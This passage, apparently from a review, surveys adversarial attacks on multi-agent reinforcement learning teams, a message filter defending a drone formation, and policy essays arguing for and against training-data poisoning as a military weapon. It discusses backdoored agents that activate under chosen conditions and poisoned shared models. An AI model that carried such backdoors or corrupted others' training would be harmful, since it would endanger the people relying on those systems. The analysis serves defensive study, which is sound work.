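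Two better-known attacks use reinforcement learning against teams that have already finished training. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) trains opponents to defeat a team even though they see only part of the scene. It divides the game into smaller ones and trains a policy for each. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) trains a compromised team member to push its teammates into bad outcomes, without access to the insides of their networks. Its tests included physical robots as well as simulations.

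In both methods, the attacker does all the learning. The victims' policies don't change, so their behaviour returns to normal once the attacker leaves. An attack on training would leave them with a worse policy even after the attacker had gone. The robot experiments show that a trained team can be vulnerable to one of its members outside a simulator, which is a serious weakness, but they don't show how easily that member could have corrupted the team's training.

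### Filtering messages between drones

Rudzītis and Chiumento designed a message filter that protects a trained drone team in flight. They used MAPPO to train three simulated drones to hold a V formation in two dimensions, for two million steps with perfect communication. Each drone has access to its own position, velocity and target, and receives the other drones' positions by radio. The filter checks the received positions before the policy uses them.

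The filter learns what normal messages look like from 100 undisturbed episodes, or about 60,000 records. It looks at how the data changes from one moment to the next, whether reported movements fit reported speeds, and how each drone's data compares with the others'. It then uses *local outlier factor*, a standard method that flags a record if it lies in a much emptier region than its nearest neighbours do. When the filter rejects a record, it substitutes an average of recent ones. This approach requires neither retraining the policy nor examples of attacks.

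Rudzītis and Chiumento simulated three faults: random noise, a constant offset, and frozen messages that repeat old data. The filter reduced the average error in the formation by 6.8% overall:

| Condition | Reduction in formation error |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 9.5% |
| Constant offset | 6.8% |
| Frozen messages | 3.8% |
| 10% of messages affected | 8.3% |
| 20% affected | 6.1% |
| 30% affected | 6.0% |

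These gains are modest, even though the filter identified bad messages with 99.9% accuracy in a separate test. After detecting a bad message, the drone still has to estimate what the true one would have been. Averages of past positions smooth out noise but lag behind a moving drone. The policy may also have depended little on the messages, since each drone already had access to its own position and target.

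The 99.9% accuracy figure is hard to reconcile with the filter's settings. Rudzītis and Chiumento set the filter to treat the most unusual 5% of the normal records as outliers, so it should reject about one in 20 normal records on similar data. It could reach 99.9% accuracy only if the test included very few normal records or if those records were more regular than the originals.

The tests did not include an attacker who knows about the filter and keeps false messages within the normal range. Rudzītis and Chiumento suggest testing this next. The filter also assumes that the policy and the 100 reference episodes are sound. If someone had corrupted the policy in training, the filter would learn to treat the resulting behaviour as normal.

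### Data poisoning as a military weapon

Some military lawyers and policy analysts already treat data poisoning as a practical weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an essay by Major Aaron Conti of the US Army, argues that the United States should covertly corrupt the training data of its adversaries' military AI. The legal basis would be Title 50 of the United States Code, which covers covert action abroad. Such action requires a formal decision by the president and notification of Congress. Conti thinks intelligence agencies could lead these operations with technical support from the Department of Defense, even in peacetime.

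The law of armed conflict doesn't strictly bind such operations outside an armed conflict, but Conti recommends following three of its principles. *Distinction* would limit the targets to military systems, *necessity* would require a concrete military advantage, and *proportionality* would rule out excessive harm to civilians. He also acknowledges that adversaries could do the same to the United States, which relies heavily on commercial, open-source and foreign data, and that they could blame the United States if a corrupted system killed civilians.

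The essay's examples concern systems that recognise vehicles, interpret terrain or manage supplies. One involves drones that misidentify American equipment, but that is a fault in image recognition, not swarm coordination. Conti gives no evidence that anyone has poisoned a swarm's training. He also says that corrupted data may make errors more likely but would not guarantee them.

The argument about proportionality depends on when poisoned models fail, as well as how often. Conti wants planners to ensure that they fail only in clearly defined military situations. Research on systems with several learners gives mixed support for this. Fang and colleagues' backdoors activated only under a chosen condition, but in simulated games where the researchers could control everything else. In Yao and colleagues' work, corrupting one agent moved the whole group to a new equilibrium, which the attacker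 couldn't freely choose. If a swarm behaved like that, a planner would struggle to predict who might be harmed.

Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, covers the subject mainly from the defender's side. He describes data poisoning as "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". His four main cases are a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted, manipulation of Wikipedia and a public image collection, a Russian-linked propaganda network, and a study of models that recommend doses of the drug warfarin. These cases support his broader concern about public data, but none involves a swarm. His section on military systems repeatedly cites Conti's essay, so the two publications shouldn't count as independent evidence.

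Hershkovitz comes closest to discussing swarms when he warns that a small "Trojan fleet" of compromised self-driving vehicles could upload false data and bias a shared navigation model. He presents no case in which this happened. The mechanism is plausible, since it is the false-update problem in federated learning, but how many vehicles an attacker would need depends on how the central program combines their updates.

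His recommendations are useful whether or not the threat to swarms is as serious as he suggests. He wants agencies to require provenance and integrity checks when developers create datasets and models, rather than at deployment, and to plan for some poisoning getting through anyway. For a policy trained entirely in simulation, the provenance record could be fairly short, covering the code, the settings, the reward weights and any calibration flights. For a swarm that learns from combat footage and its members' updates, the record would grow with every mission, and some of the data would come from places where the enemy can influence what the sensors record.
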